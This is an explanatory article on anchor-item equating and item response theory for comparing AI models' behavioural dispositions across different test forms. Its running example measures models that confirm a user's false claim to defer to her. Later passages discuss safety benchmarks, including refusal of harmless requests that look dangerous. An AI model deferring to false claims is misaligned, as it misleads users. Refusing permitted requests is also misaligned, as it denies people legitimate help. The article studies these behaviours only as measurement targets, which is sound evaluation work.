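# Anchor-item equating: placing AI models on one scale of behavioural disposition

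## Why can't models that faced different choices be compared by their raw scores?

Anchor-item equating is a technique from educational testing for comparing people who sat different versions of a test. Each version has some questions of its own and a few, called anchor items, that appear in every version. Because everyone answers the anchor items, a statistician can use them to work out how much of a difference in marks comes from the people and how much from the versions they sat.

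In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, Moses (2025) traces this problem to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for selecting American recruits in the First World War. Its makers wrote several versions to prevent cheating and then had to check that the versions were about equally hard. The SAT, the American college admissions test, began using anchor items in 1941.

People who evaluate AI models now face the same problem when they measure what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. They want to know how it behaves when it has several options: whether it refuses, agrees with the user or avoids a risk. A stable tendency to choose one kind of option over another is a disposition. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "propensity" for a similar idea, and criticises evaluators for usually reducing it to a single rate, which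 changes with the mixture of situations in the benchmark. If two teams use different mixtures, their percentages aren't comparable, even though they look alike.

### One item, two forms

Suppose the disposition is deference to the user. A user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, says she is about to print this in a school quiz, and asks for a quick confirmation. The model can confirm the claim, which scores 1, or correct it, which scores 0. The choice that scores 1 can be the worse one, as it clearly is here. This situation is an item, meaning a choice situation whose wording, options and scoring rule are the same for every model that receives it. A form is the set of items given to one model or group of models. An anchor item appears unchanged in two or more forms and links their scales.

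Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so an evaluator can give a model the same item a hundred times and count how often it confirms the claim. Models confirm some items more often than others. For example, a model that confirms a claim containing a small error may still not confirm that two and two make five.

Suppose one team tests model A and another tests model B. Each form has six items, three of which are anchors. The figures are invented and give the share of trials in which each model made the scored choice.

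| Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Anchor 3 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Three items in A's form only | 0.88 each | not asked |
| Three items in B's form only | not asked | 0.27 each |
| Average over the whole form | 0.69 | 0.49 |

B gave in more often than A on every item that both models answered, but A looks more deferential by 20 percentage points if you read only the bottom row.

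B's lead is easier to see in odds, the chance of a choice divided by the chance of its absence. On the first anchor, A's odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and B's are about 7.4 to 1. On the second, A's are 1 to 1 and B's are about 2.7 to 1. B's odds are about 2.7 times A's on all three anchors, although the gap in percentage points is 15 on the first and 23 on the other two. Statisticians therefore prefer to use the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. A's three rates are 1, 0 and −1 logits and B's are 2, 1 and 0, so B is exactly one logit higher on every anchor.

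Averaging corrects for differences in test length. In *Equitable Test Equating*, a short teaching note, Al gets 9 of 10 questions right and Bob gets 15 of 20, so Bob has the higher raw score but Al has the higher percentage. Percentages don't correct for how hard the questions were or, when the test measures dispositions, how tempting the choices were.

With only these two models, the six unshared items add no evidence to the comparison. When A confirms 88% of the time on an item that no other model has answered, A may be deferential, or the item may prompt almost any model to confirm, and repeating the item can't show which. Such items become useful once a reference panel, a wider group of models, has answered them along with the anchors, because the panel's answers show how strongly each item prompts models to confirm.

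Adaptive testing makes raw rates nearly useless for comparing models. It chooses each item based on the model's answers so far, and the most informative item is generally one where the model is about equally likely to make either choice. A very deferential model and a very stubborn one can therefore both finish near 50% after answering quite different items.

### The two logistic response models

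To work out what A would have done on B's form, one needs a formula that turns a model's disposition and an item's pull into a probability. Psychometricians call such a formula a response model, and the body of methods around it item response theory. Georg Rasch published the simplest one in 1960:

P(x = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here x is 1 if the model makes the scored choice and 0 if it does not, P is the probability, and exp is the exponential function. The model's position on the disposition scale is θ (theta). The item location, b, is the point on the same scale at which a model makes the scored choice half the time. The log-odds of the scored choice, measured in logits, are therefore θ − b.

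If model A is placed at θ = 0, the anchors sit at −1, 0 and 1, and B sits at 1. The three items that only A answered sit at −2, where even a model with a fairly low θ tends to confirm, and the three that only B answered sit at 2. Filling the table's empty cells with the formula shows that B would have confirmed about 95% of the time on A's easy items, and A about 12% of the time on B's hard ones. On A's form the averages would have been 0.69 for A and 0.83 for B, and on B's form 0.31 for A and 0.49 for B. B scores higher on both forms, but switching forms changes either model's average by more than 0.30, about twice the largest gap between the two models on either form.

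The raw average is a much better guide when all the models answer the same form. If the Rasch formula holds, a model's total score contains all the information its answers give about θ, as Moses notes, so ranking models by total score also ranks them by θ. The reversal in the example comes entirely from the difference between the forms.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, show that even a shared form can mislead when the models' profiles differ. They studied tests of ability, where b is the difficulty of a question. Suppose two models do equally well on easy questions and very differently on hard ones. Their scores will be nearly equal on a benchmark of mostly easy questions. Sun, Yu and colleagues prove that the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the intended mix of questions by at most L × W, where W is the average distance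 the questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the intended mix, and L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. If the gap on the intended mix is larger than L × W, the benchmark ranks the two models in the right order. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks they examined, W was at least a tenth of the full range when the target was an even spread of difficulty. Under the Rasch formula, a shared form cannot reverse the order of two models, because the model with the higher θ has the higher probability on every item. With separate forms, different item locations are enough to reverse it.

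The Rasch formula treats all items as equally sharp. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) drops that restriction:

P(x = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new parameter a is the item's discrimination, which sets how quickly the probability rises as θ passes the item's location. A model whose θ is one unit above the location makes the scored choice 88% of the time if a = 2, but only 62% if a = 0.5. If a = 1 for every item, the formula is the same as Rasch's. When a varies between items, a plain total is no longer the best summary, because answers to items with higher discrimination give more information about θ. The usual estimate therefore weights each answer by its item's discrimination.

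Evaluators have already extended the 2PL from ability to behaviour. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) sets x to 1 when a model responds safely. It distinguishes the "safety score", the raw fraction of items that the model handled safely, from θ, which it calls latent safety ability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Within every benchmark the discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten, and statistical tests rejected the equal-discrimination assumption on all eight. The Rasch formula, which makes that assumption, is therefore convenient for teaching but probably describes safety items of this kind poorly.

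Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also point out that, unlike a raw pass rate, an estimate of θ stays on a common scale when different models answer different subsets of the items. They had a large pool of models answer the same benchmarks before cutting them into short tests, so the item locations and discriminations were already on one scale. Two teams who each calibrate their own form, estimating its locations and discriminations from their own data, don't start with a shared scale.

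Both formulas also make the strong assumption that a model with a higher θ has a higher probability of the scored choice on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the observation that real models can differ systematically in which items favour them. In the invented example, B leads by one logit on three anchors. The inference that B would also have led on the other six items depends on the formula, because nobody gave those items to both models. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues go further and argue that a curve that only rises is the wrong shape wherever both too much and too little of a tendency do harm.

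### No natural zero and no natural unit

Even if both teams fit the 2PL carefully, the θ values for their models cannot go into one ranking, because the models' answers do not determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit.

The proof takes two lines, and Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, set it out in full. Choose any positive number *A* and any number *B* (the customary letters, which have nothing to do with models A and B). Replace every θ by *A*θ + *B*, every b by *A*b + *B*, and every a by a/*A*. The quantity inside the formula becomes

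(a/*A*) × ((*A*θ + *B*) − (*A*b + *B*)) = (a/*A*) × *A*(θ − b) = a(θ − b)

which is what it was before. Every probability stays the same, so no data, however plentiful, can favour one version over the other.

With *A* = 10 and *B* = 50, model A moves from 0 to 50 and model B from 1 to 60. The middle anchor moves from 0 to 50, and its discrimination falls from 1 to 0.1. Model B's log-odds on that anchor are still 0.1 × (60 − 50) = 1, so its rate is still 0.73. The Rasch formula fixes every discrimination at 1, which also fixes the unit, so only the zero point can be chosen freely.

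The data do not determine the scale's zero point or unit, so the software sets them by convention, usually by giving the group under test an average θ of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero then means only "average for this group". A team that calibrates its form on forty very deferential models and a team that uses forty stubborn ones will both report an average of 0. A model at 0.5 on the first team's scale may well be more deferential than a model at 1.5 on the second team's.

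Briggs, in *IRT Equating using mirt*, demonstrates this with simulated students, whose true abilities he knows because he generated them. Two groups of 500 take different 20-question forms that share ten questions. The first group has a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second is better and less varied, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. When he calibrates the forms separately, the software gives both groups a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the output doesn't show the real difference between them.

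The difference between the groups reappears in the anchor items. The tenth question has the same true location in both forms, yet 40% of the first group and 55% of the second answer it correctly. The separate calibrations place it at 0.40 in one form and −0.26 in the other. Because the software treats the two groups as equal, it can account for the second group's better answers only by estimating the question as easier. The other anchors tend to shift in the same direction, and this shared shift reflects the true difference between the groups.

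Cook and Eignor add that if the response model holds, two calibrations of this kind differ only in zero and unit, so a single straight-line conversion puts them on the same scale. The conversion requires two numbers, *A* and *B*, which must be found from the anchor items. Until then, a difference between a θ from one form and a θ from the other reflects the forms' arbitrary zeros as well as any difference between the models.

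### Linking and equating

Linking is any procedure that expresses results from different forms on one scale, and equating is the strictest kind. According to Moses, scores from two successfully equated forms are interchangeable and can be used for any purpose as if they came from the same test. Weaker kinds of linking give comparable scales, which may hold only for the group that supplied the data.

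*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) gives the standard list of conditions for equating. The forms must measure the same construct, or underlying trait, with equal reliability. The conversion from the first form to the second must be the exact inverse of the conversion back (symmetry). It must make no difference to a test-taker which form she gets (equity). The conversion must be the same whichever group of test-takers supplied the data (population invariance). Moses gives a later version that adds equal conditions of measurement, and reports that specialists regard the conditions as goals and do not expect any real pair of tests to meet them all perfectly.

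A comparison of AI dispositions can easily meet some of these conditions. Symmetry depends on the conversion method. A straight-line conversion has an exact inverse, whereas a regression that predicts one score from the other does not. A single team can largely keep testing conditions equal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, ran all their models with the same randomness setting and answer-length limit. Results that two teams published separately will often not meet this condition, for ordinary reasons such as a different system prompt.

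Equal reliability, roughly the same freedom from random error, can also be achieved. Evaluators can give an AI model thousands of items, which is rarely possible with a person, and can lengthen the less reliable form until both are equally reliable. Fisher (2001), in *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a hostile review of Dorans and Holland's paper, calls equal reliability more a convenience than a requirement.

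Equity is hard to achieve. The statistician Frederic Lord, whom Cook and Eignor quote, defined equated scores as those for which the choice of test is "a matter of indifference to each examinee". He concluded that, strictly speaking, nobody can equate the observed scores of two tests that differ in difficulty. An AI model presumably has no stake in which form it gets, but the evaluator does, because one form may measure the model more precisely. In the invented example, if the item locations are known and model B answers each item once, the standard error of its θ is about 0.94 logits on its own form and about 1.21 on A's form. The error is larger on A's form because three of the items there are so tempting for B that its answers are nearly certain in advance. The two forms give estimates of the same value on the same scale, but the estimates are not equally precise. Equating measures of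 disposition will usually produce a common scale without equal precision, unless someone builds the forms to match.

Most comparisons are likely to fail on the same-construct condition. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models' estimated levels on two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89. The models' levels on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that merely look dangerous, had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with those two. Although all three are "safety" benchmarks, a model that does well on the first two tends to do badly on the third. A single dimension accounted for only 47% of the variance across the eight benchmarks. If an evaluator linked a form made of harmful requests to one made of harmless requests, the resulting scores would mean very little.

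Response habits cause the same problem less visibly. A model may confirm a user's mistake because it defers to users, or because it tends to say "yes" whatever the question. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) makes this point about questionnaires in which agreement nearly always counts towards the trait. A habit of agreeing then raises the score just as the trait does, and the two cannot be separated using the score alone. The remedy is to include items on which agreement counts against the trait, which for deference means items where the deferential answer is "no". If only one form has such items, the two forms measure different things even though both are labelled "deference".

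The remaining condition, population invariance, means that an evaluator should get the same conversion from one developer's AI models as from another's, and from last year's models as from this year's. Fitting a response model does not guarantee this. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that invariance across groups is a substantive condition that may fail. An evaluator can check it by splitting the reference panel, computing the conversion in each part and comparing the results. Dorans and Holland devised two measures of how much such conversions differ.

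They singled out this condition because, they warned, anyone can run the linking arithmetic on two unsuitable tests, and the data rarely show that something has gone wrong. Fisher thinks the warning is too gloomy. He replies that measures of fit and plots of the items' locations in different groups give plenty of signs to anyone who looks. AI evaluators are well placed to make these checks, since they normally keep every answer to every item. But a plot that compares an item's location in two groups needs both groups to have answered that item, and in the invented example both groups answered only three of the nine items.

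## What must the tests or the models have in common?

Giving both models all nine items would make the forms identical, so evaluators wouldn't need anchors. They often can't do this, partly because of cost.

This takes a lot of testing, though. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used 5,600 items from HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. They found that estimates from about 41 well-chosen items were within 0.16 of the full-set estimate on average, on a scale where models range from roughly −3 to 3. Dispositions take more runs per item, because the evaluator has to repeat each item to get a rate. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, measured, among other things, how well models resist a user's pressure to agree. They ran each of that test's 416 items 40 times, for a total of 16,640 conversations per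 model.

Many items also stop distinguishing between models. Wang and colleagues mention two models that score 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but differ by more than 20 points on the harder SuperGPQA. An item on which every current model makes the same choice doesn't help to rank them, but costs as much to run as any other. Li and colleagues therefore discard items that more than 95% of models get right. When evaluators replace such items, they don't have the older models' answers to the new ones.

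Often nobody can go back and collect those answers. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, researchers have only the answers it already gave. Developers may also keep test items private to stop them leaking into training data, so other teams can't run those items on their own models.

Finally, some items are generated for one particular model. Wang and colleagues built a search procedure that adds complications, such as a role-play frame or a persuasive rebuttal, to a plain request. It tests the results on a target model and favours combinations that the model passes about half the time. These items are very informative about the target, but at first no other model has answered them.

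### Designs for an incomplete grid

In the grids below, a row is a group of models, a column is a block of items, and a tick means that the group answered the block. In the single-group design, everyone answers everything:

| | Form X | Form Y |
|---|---|---|
| All models | ✓ | ✓ |

Any difference between the average scores on X and Y must then come from the forms. Moses warns that when people take the tests, tiredness, practice and the order of the forms can invalidate this inference. These effects need not arise with AI models, because an evaluator can start every item in a fresh conversation.

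Testing companies often use equivalent groups instead. They hand out the two forms alternately, so that chance decides who gets which:

| | Form X | Form Y |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | ✓ | |
| Other half | | ✓ |

If both halves are large random samples from one population, they have nearly the same average, so the difference in scores again reflects the forms. The forms need not share any items, and no one needs to take both.

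Two teams testing AI models can't use this shortcut, because nobody draws models at random from a population. A modest number of developers decide which models to release, many of these models are variants of one another, and each team tests the ones it can access.

A single team could split its own 40 models at random into two groups of 20, but chance alone would typically separate the groups' averages by about 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for two groups of 2,000 students. The team would also have access to every model and both forms, so it may as well give some items to all the models.

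The anchor design accepts that the groups differ and measures the difference:

| | Items only in X | Anchor items | Items only in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1's models | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Team 2's models | | ✓ | ✓ |

Moses calls this the NEAT design, for "nonequivalent groups with anchor test", and notes that it contains two single-group designs, one for each group. The design requires an assumption about the empty cells, which is that what the anchors show about the two groups also holds for the items that one group was not given.

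Anchors do not help if the analyst treats the groups as one population. *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs* (Eggen and Verhelst, 2011) simulated 1,000 weaker students with an average ability of −1 and 1,000 stronger students with an average of 1. The weaker group took items 1 to 6 and the stronger group took items 4 to 9, so items 4 to 6 were the anchors.

Eggen and Verhelst first fitted all the answers as if the students' abilities followed a single bell curve. Item 3, which only the weaker group took, has a true location of −0.5 logits, and item 7, which only the stronger group took, has a true location of 0.5. The fit placed both at 0.05, as if they were equally hard, because it attributed part of the difference between the groups to the items. With a separate curve for each group, the estimates were −0.50 and 0.59.

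Even separate curves may not be enough when test-takers choose their own form or get one that suits their ability. Miyazaki, Hoshino and colleagues (2009) warn in *A New Concurrent Calibration Method for Nonequivalent Group Design under Nonrandom Assignment* that the usual methods, including those that allow for several groups, can then give severely biased results unless the analyst also models how people came to their forms. Their own method does so by letting the choice of form depend on test scores. A similar problem arises when a developer publishes results only on benchmarks where its models do well.

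Eggen and Verhelst show that the standard analysis remains correct if the choice of items depends only on answers already recorded, and those answers stay in the data. Adaptive testing can meet this condition. If a model is given a harder form because of its developer's reputation, the condition fails unless the analyst includes the grouping by reputation in the calculation.

Conditional maximum likelihood estimates item locations by comparing answers among test-takers with the same total score. According to *Conditional Statistical Inference with Multistage Testing Designs*, it needs neither a random sample nor an assumed spread of ability in the population. That suits AI models well, but the method relies on the unweighted total score, so it works under the Rasch formula and not under the 2PL, which safety items seem to need.

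### Models in common

Two forms can also share models:

| | Form X | Form Y |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1's models | ✓ | |
| Models that both teams tested | ✓ | ✓ |
| Team 2's models | | ✓ |

The models in the middle row serve as anchors. If the two scales use the same units and these models' θ values average 0.4 on X's scale and −0.3 on Y's, the zeros of the scales are 0.7 apart.

Li and colleagues use this kind of link in ATLAS, their adaptive testing system. They had 3,467 models' answers to 5,600 HellaSwag items, and fitting them all at once would have taken too much computation. So they split the items into 50 subsets with no items in common and calibrated each subset separately, which produced 50 scales, each with its own zero and unit. Because every model had answered every subset, the models' average and spread should be the same on all 50 scales, so they rescaled the subsets to make them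 match.

ATLAS had an unusually easy version of the problem. Its grid was complete, and the gaps existed only because the computation was split up. Li and colleagues argue that linking forms through common respondents works better for language models than for people, who get tired and learn from one form to the next. They are right, but the shared model must have the same version, system prompt and settings on both forms, and the forms must measure the same disposition.

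The double anchor, which the psychometrician David Vale described in 1986, has both kinds of overlap:

| | Items only in X | Anchor items | Items only in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1's models | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Models that both teams tested | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Team 2's models | | ✓ | ✓ |

The main advantage of having both items and models in common is that the evaluator can link the scales through the items, then separately through the models, and check whether the two results agree.

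*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* combines records from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford's HELM. The records overlap in both items and models, since both leaderboards used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 22 models appear on both. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplies most of the data on the items. HELM adds older closed models such as gpt-4-1106-preview and claude-3-sonnet-20240229, which the analysis could place using their old answers.

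The link assumes that each of the 22 models has the same ability in a given subject on both leaderboards. This could be false, because one leaderboard recorded the likelihood of each answer option and the other recorded only whether the answer was right.

The last design links new results to a calibrated pool, a stock of items whose locations are already on one scale:

| | Pool items | New items |
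|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | ✓ | |
| New models | some | ✓ |

The new models answer the new items along with some pool items, which serve as anchors. Moses notes that the anchors can come from anywhere in the pool, whereas the ordinary anchor design needs items from one particular earlier form. This flexibility depends on the response model, because only that model places all the pool items on one scale.

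### What two models and a few anchors can establish

Suppose only one model takes each form, as in the example of models A and B. Write L for the log-odds of the scored choice. Under the Rasch formula, the two models' log-odds on anchor j are

L_Aj = θ_A − b_j

L_Bj = θ_B − b_j

and subtracting the second from the first gives

L_Aj − L_Bj = θ_A − θ_B

The anchor's location cancels out, so each anchor gives a separate estimate of the gap between the models. In the example, B is one logit above A on all three anchors.

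For item k, which only A answered, there is just one equation:

L_Ak = θ_A − b_k

The location b_k appears nowhere else, so any value of θ_A fits. Model A confirmed 88% of the time on such an item, which is 2 logits. This result fits equally well if θ_A is 0 and the item is at −2, or if θ_A is 5 and the item is at 3. Each further item of this kind adds one observation and one unknown, so even a thousand of them would leave the gap between A and B as uncertain as before.

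Counting the observations and unknowns gives the same result. The two models produced twelve rates. There are ten unknowns, because nine item locations and two dispositions make eleven, and fixing the arbitrary zero of the scale removes one. The two spare observations come from the anchors, and the evaluator can use them to check whether the three anchors give the same gap between the models. With m anchors there are m − 1 such checks, however many unshared items the forms contain.

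The unshared items would carry some information if both sets had been drawn at random from one large pool, because it would then be reasonable to assume that the two sets are about equally tempting on average. Teams that write their own items can't make that assumption.

With the 2PL, the anchors establish less. The difference on an anchor is now

L_Aj − L_Bj = a_j(θ_A − θ_B)

and both factors on the right are unknown. A difference of one logit fits a discrimination of 1 and a gap of 1, but it fits a discrimination of 0.5 and a gap of 2 equally well. With only two models, the size of the gap is therefore a matter of convention. The anchors still show which model is higher, as long as their discriminations are positive, and how sharp each anchor is relative to the others.

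Once a third model answers the anchors, the distances between models can be compared. If C differs from A by twice as many logits as B does on every anchor, then C is twice as far from A on the θ scale, whatever the unit. If the ratio differs between anchors by more than chance allows, the 2PL is wrong for at least some of them. In general, N models answering m anchors provide (N − 1)(m − 1) checks under the Rasch formula and (N − 2)(m − 1) under the 2PL. With only two models, the 2PL has no checks and fits any pair perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence for it.

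### More trials or more models?

Repeated trials reduce the chance error in each rate. With 100 trials per anchor, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 0.19 logits, and with 10,000 it falls to about 0.02. A single trial per anchor would be almost useless, because it can only give a rate of 0% or 100%, and the log-odds of both are infinite. For the same reason, if a model confirms an anchor in all 100 trials, we learn only that its log-odds there are high.

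But all the trials of one model come from the same θ, so they fix only one point on an item's curve, though very precisely. They can't be used to estimate the curve's slope or where the item would sit for other models. More trials also don't average out a model's quirks. If B shows the behaviour on the second anchor more often than its θ predicts, 10,000 trials will measure that quirk precisely, but it will still distort the comparison.

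An evaluator could run one model under several system prompts to get several points on the curve. She would have to assume that the prompts change the model's disposition without changing what the items measure, and that assumption seems hard to defend.

A reference panel can locate an item that only one of the two models answered, which the repeats can't do. Suppose a third model, C, answers the anchors and also one of the items that only A had answered. The anchors place C at −1. On the extra item C confirms 73% of the time, or 1 logit, so the item must be at −2. Model A's 2 logits on that item, which couldn't be used to estimate θ_A before, now imply that θ_A is 0, in agreement with the anchors.

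If C is the only panel model, any quirk in how it answers the item shifts the item's estimated location. A larger panel averages such quirks out. Under the 2PL, the item has a slope as well as a location, so at least two panel models with different θ values must answer it, and a third is needed to check the fit.

Wang and colleagues apply this to the items that their search finds for a single model. Their panel is nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answers every item 40 times, and the researchers use the Rasch formula to convert the counts into locations.

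To test the method, they ran the search on each panel model in turn. Models with a higher θ received items with higher locations, with a rank correlation between 0.90 and 0.97 in the four categories they tested. When they located each model's items using only the other eight models' answers, the correlation was still between 0.82 and 0.97. So a panel can locate items written for one model without relying on that model's answers.

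The items' locations depend somewhat on which models are in the panel. When Wang and colleagues removed one model and recalibrated, a typical item moved by about 0.1 logits, and one in twenty moved by at least 0.34 to 0.52 logits, depending on the category. The models' positions moved by at most 0.08 logits, since each is estimated from hundreds of items. An evaluator can therefore trust a model's position on such a scale more than the location of any single item.

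The repeated trials made it possible to check the Rasch formula. With 40 trials, chance alone should make an observed rate differ from the true one by about 0.08 when the true rate is one half. On the items found for each model, the typical difference between the observed rate and the Rasch prediction was between 0.14 and 0.34. These differences are too large to be chance, so the models must differ on particular items in ways that one disposition per model and one location per item can't describe. With one trial per item, Wang and colleagues could not have separated chance error from error in the formula.

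A panel also helps less with a model unlike any of its members. On refusing harmful requests, the panel ranged from −0.76 to 1.05, while a new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, was estimated at 3.60. The search found 50 new items near Falcon's halfway point, 47 of them usable, and the estimate moved to 3.28.

The locations of those new items also had to come from the panel's responses. Under the Rasch formula, the panel's most cautious member would refuse an item at 3.3 about four times in 40 trials, and its least cautious member less than once. These locations therefore depend on a few refusals, and any misfit at that end of the scale directly affects Falcon's score. An evaluator who expects to test very cautious models should include some in the panel from the start.

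## How is one scale converted into another?

When two teams calibrate their own forms, they each estimate the locations and discriminations of the same anchors, but on different scales. Stocking and Lord (1982), in *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory*, call this a common problem in testing. To solve it, the teams look for the linear conversion that makes the two sets of estimates agree as closely as possible. They can do this by exchanging only their anchor estimates, without sharing their models' answers. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Simultaneous Linking and Separate Calibration with Stocking-Lord Method*, note that testing programmes often prefer separate calibration because it doesn't require all the data to be available at once.

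If X is the scale to keep and Y the scale to convert, the line is

θ_X = *A*θ_Y + *B*

b_X = *A*b_Y + *B*

a_X = a_Y / *A*

Psychometricians assumed this straight-line form for decades, and *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* finally derived it formally.

### Matching averages and spreads

The simplest methods choose *A* and *B* so that the anchors have the same average and spread on both scales. Mean/sigma, which dates from 1977, uses only the anchors' locations:

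*A* = SD(b_X) / SD(b_Y)

*B* = mean(b_X) − *A* × mean(b_Y)

SD is the standard deviation, and the calculation includes only the anchors. Here is an invented example with four of them.

| | Location on X | Location on Y | Y location after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Anchor 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Anchor 4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
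| Standard deviation | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The ratio of the standard deviations gives *A* = 1.25, and *B* is then 0.25 − 1.25 × (−0.20) = 0.5. Suppose team Y places one of its models at 0.6 and team X places one of its own at 0.9. On scale X, team Y's model is at 1.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.25, so it is more deferential than team X's model by 0.35, even though its unconverted score is lower.

Mean/mean takes *A* from the discriminations instead:

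*A* = mean(a_Y) / mean(a_X)

The formula for *B* stays the same. If every anchor has a discrimination of 1 on X and 1.25 on Y, mean/mean also gives *A* = 1.25. A common variant, mean/geometric mean, replaces the ordinary averages of the discriminations with geometric ones, so a single anchor with very high discrimination has less influence.

All these methods would give the same line if the estimates were perfect, but real estimates contain error. In Briggs's simulation, the correct values were *A* = 0.8 and *B* = 0.5, the second group's true standard deviation and mean. Using the same ten anchors, mean/mean gave *A* = 0.71 and *B* = 0.58, while mean/sigma gave *A* = 0.51 and *B* = 0.45. Mean/sigma's *A* was so low because the second calibration placed two easy anchors at −3.3 and −2.5, far from the rest, which inflated the standard deviation in the denominator. Without those two anchors,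 its *A* would have been 0.68.

Such extreme locations are often poor estimates for items with nearly flat curves. For example, an item with a discrimination of 0.36 and a location of −3.3 seems very different from one with 0.45 and −2.7, but for any model between −2 and 2, their probabilities of the scored choice differ by less than four percentage points. The data barely distinguish them, yet mean/sigma treats the 0.6 between their locations as a real distance. Liu and colleagues report that Stocking and Lord objected to moment methods such as mean/sigma, which are based on averages and spreads, because they don't use all the estimates together.

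### Matching the curves

Haebara's method and the Stocking–Lord method compare probabilities, so it matters little which combination of location and discrimination produced them. Write P_Xj(θ) for the probability of the scored choice on anchor j according to X's calibration. Write P_Yj(θ) for the same probability according to Y's calibration after conversion, that is, with discrimination a_Yj/*A* and location *A*b_Yj + *B*. A computer then searches for the *A* and *B* that make a loss, a measure of total mismatch, as small as possible. The two losses are

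Haebara: Σ_k w_k Σ_j [P_Xj(θ_k) − P_Yj(θ_k)]²

Stocking–Lord: Σ_k w_k [Σ_j P_Xj(θ_k) − Σ_j P_Yj(θ_k)]²

where the θ_k are points along the scale and w_k is the weight given to each.

Haebara's method squares the difference between the two curves for each anchor, then adds up the squares. Stocking–Lord first adds up each set of curves, which gives the expected number of scored choices on the whole set of anchors, then squares the difference between the two totals. In the four-anchor example, at θ = 0 and before any conversion, Y's curves lie above X's by 0.09, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.09. This point adds 0.045 to Haebara's loss. The expected totals are 1.79 on X and 2.21 on Y, which adds 0.175 to the Stocking–Lord loss. With *A* = 1.25 and *B* = 0.5, both losses fall to zero.

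If one anchor's curve is 0.1 too high at some θ and another's is 0.1 too low, the Haebara loss counts both errors, but in the Stocking–Lord loss they cancel. The Stocking–Lord fit can therefore look good even when individual anchors are off in opposite directions, so an evaluator who uses it should also plot the curves separately.

She also has to choose the weights. According to *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning*, Haebara originally weighted each point on the scale by the number of test-takers with estimates there, and a bell curve closely approximates those weights. In simulations, bell-curve weights gave smaller errors than equal weights because they emphasise the middle of the scale, where the estimates are more precise. A panel of 40 AI models will usually leave gaps along the scale, so a smooth curve over the range that both panels cover seems better than the raw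 counts. If the evaluator places the same weights along Y to convert X to Y, the resulting line may differ slightly from the inverse of the line from Y to X. She can avoid this by calculating one line and inverting it.

In Briggs's simulation, Stocking–Lord gave *A* = 0.67 and *B* = 0.49. Of the three methods, it came closest to the true *B*, but mean/mean came closer to the true *A*. One simulated data set isn't enough to rank the methods.

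### What *A* and *B* absorb

If each team's software gives its panel an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, *B* accounts for the difference between the panels' averages and *A* accounts for the ratio of their standard deviations. In the four-anchor example, panel Y's models average 0.5 on X's scale, with a standard deviation of 1.25.

Neither *A* nor *B* describes a particular model. If team Y adds five very deferential models to its panel, the zero and unit of its scale change, and so do *A* and *B*. But the converted positions of its other models stay the same, apart from estimation error.

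*B* also includes the effect of anything else that shifts all of panel Y's answers equally. Suppose team Y uses a system prompt that makes every model one logit more deferential on every item. The panel's answers to the anchor items will then be more deferential, and the converted scores will describe how the models behave with that prompt. The anchor data cannot separate the prompt's effect from the models' own deference.

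The panels may also differ in how consistently their models choose. Suppose panel Y's log-odds on every item are k times what they would be under team X's conditions. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls a model's randomness, has this effect when the model answers with a single token. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so a model that made a choice 73% of the time would make it 88% of the time.

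The Rasch formula sets every discrimination to 1, so greater consistency can appear only as greater distance. The anchors and models on Y's scale are k times as far apart as on X's, and mean/sigma corrects for this with *A* = 1/k. If both teams in the example had used the Rasch formula, the outermost anchors would be 2.5 logits apart for panel X and 2.0 for panel Y, which would mean that panel Y chose less consistently, with k = 0.8.

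Rasch analysts normally set *A* to 1 and allow only a shift. In the example, the shift is 0.45, and the model at 0.6 moves to 1.05 instead of 1.25. The lowest anchor then ends up 0.25 too high and the highest 0.25 too low. When the errors at the two ends have opposite signs like this, the evaluator should suspect that the two scales have different units.

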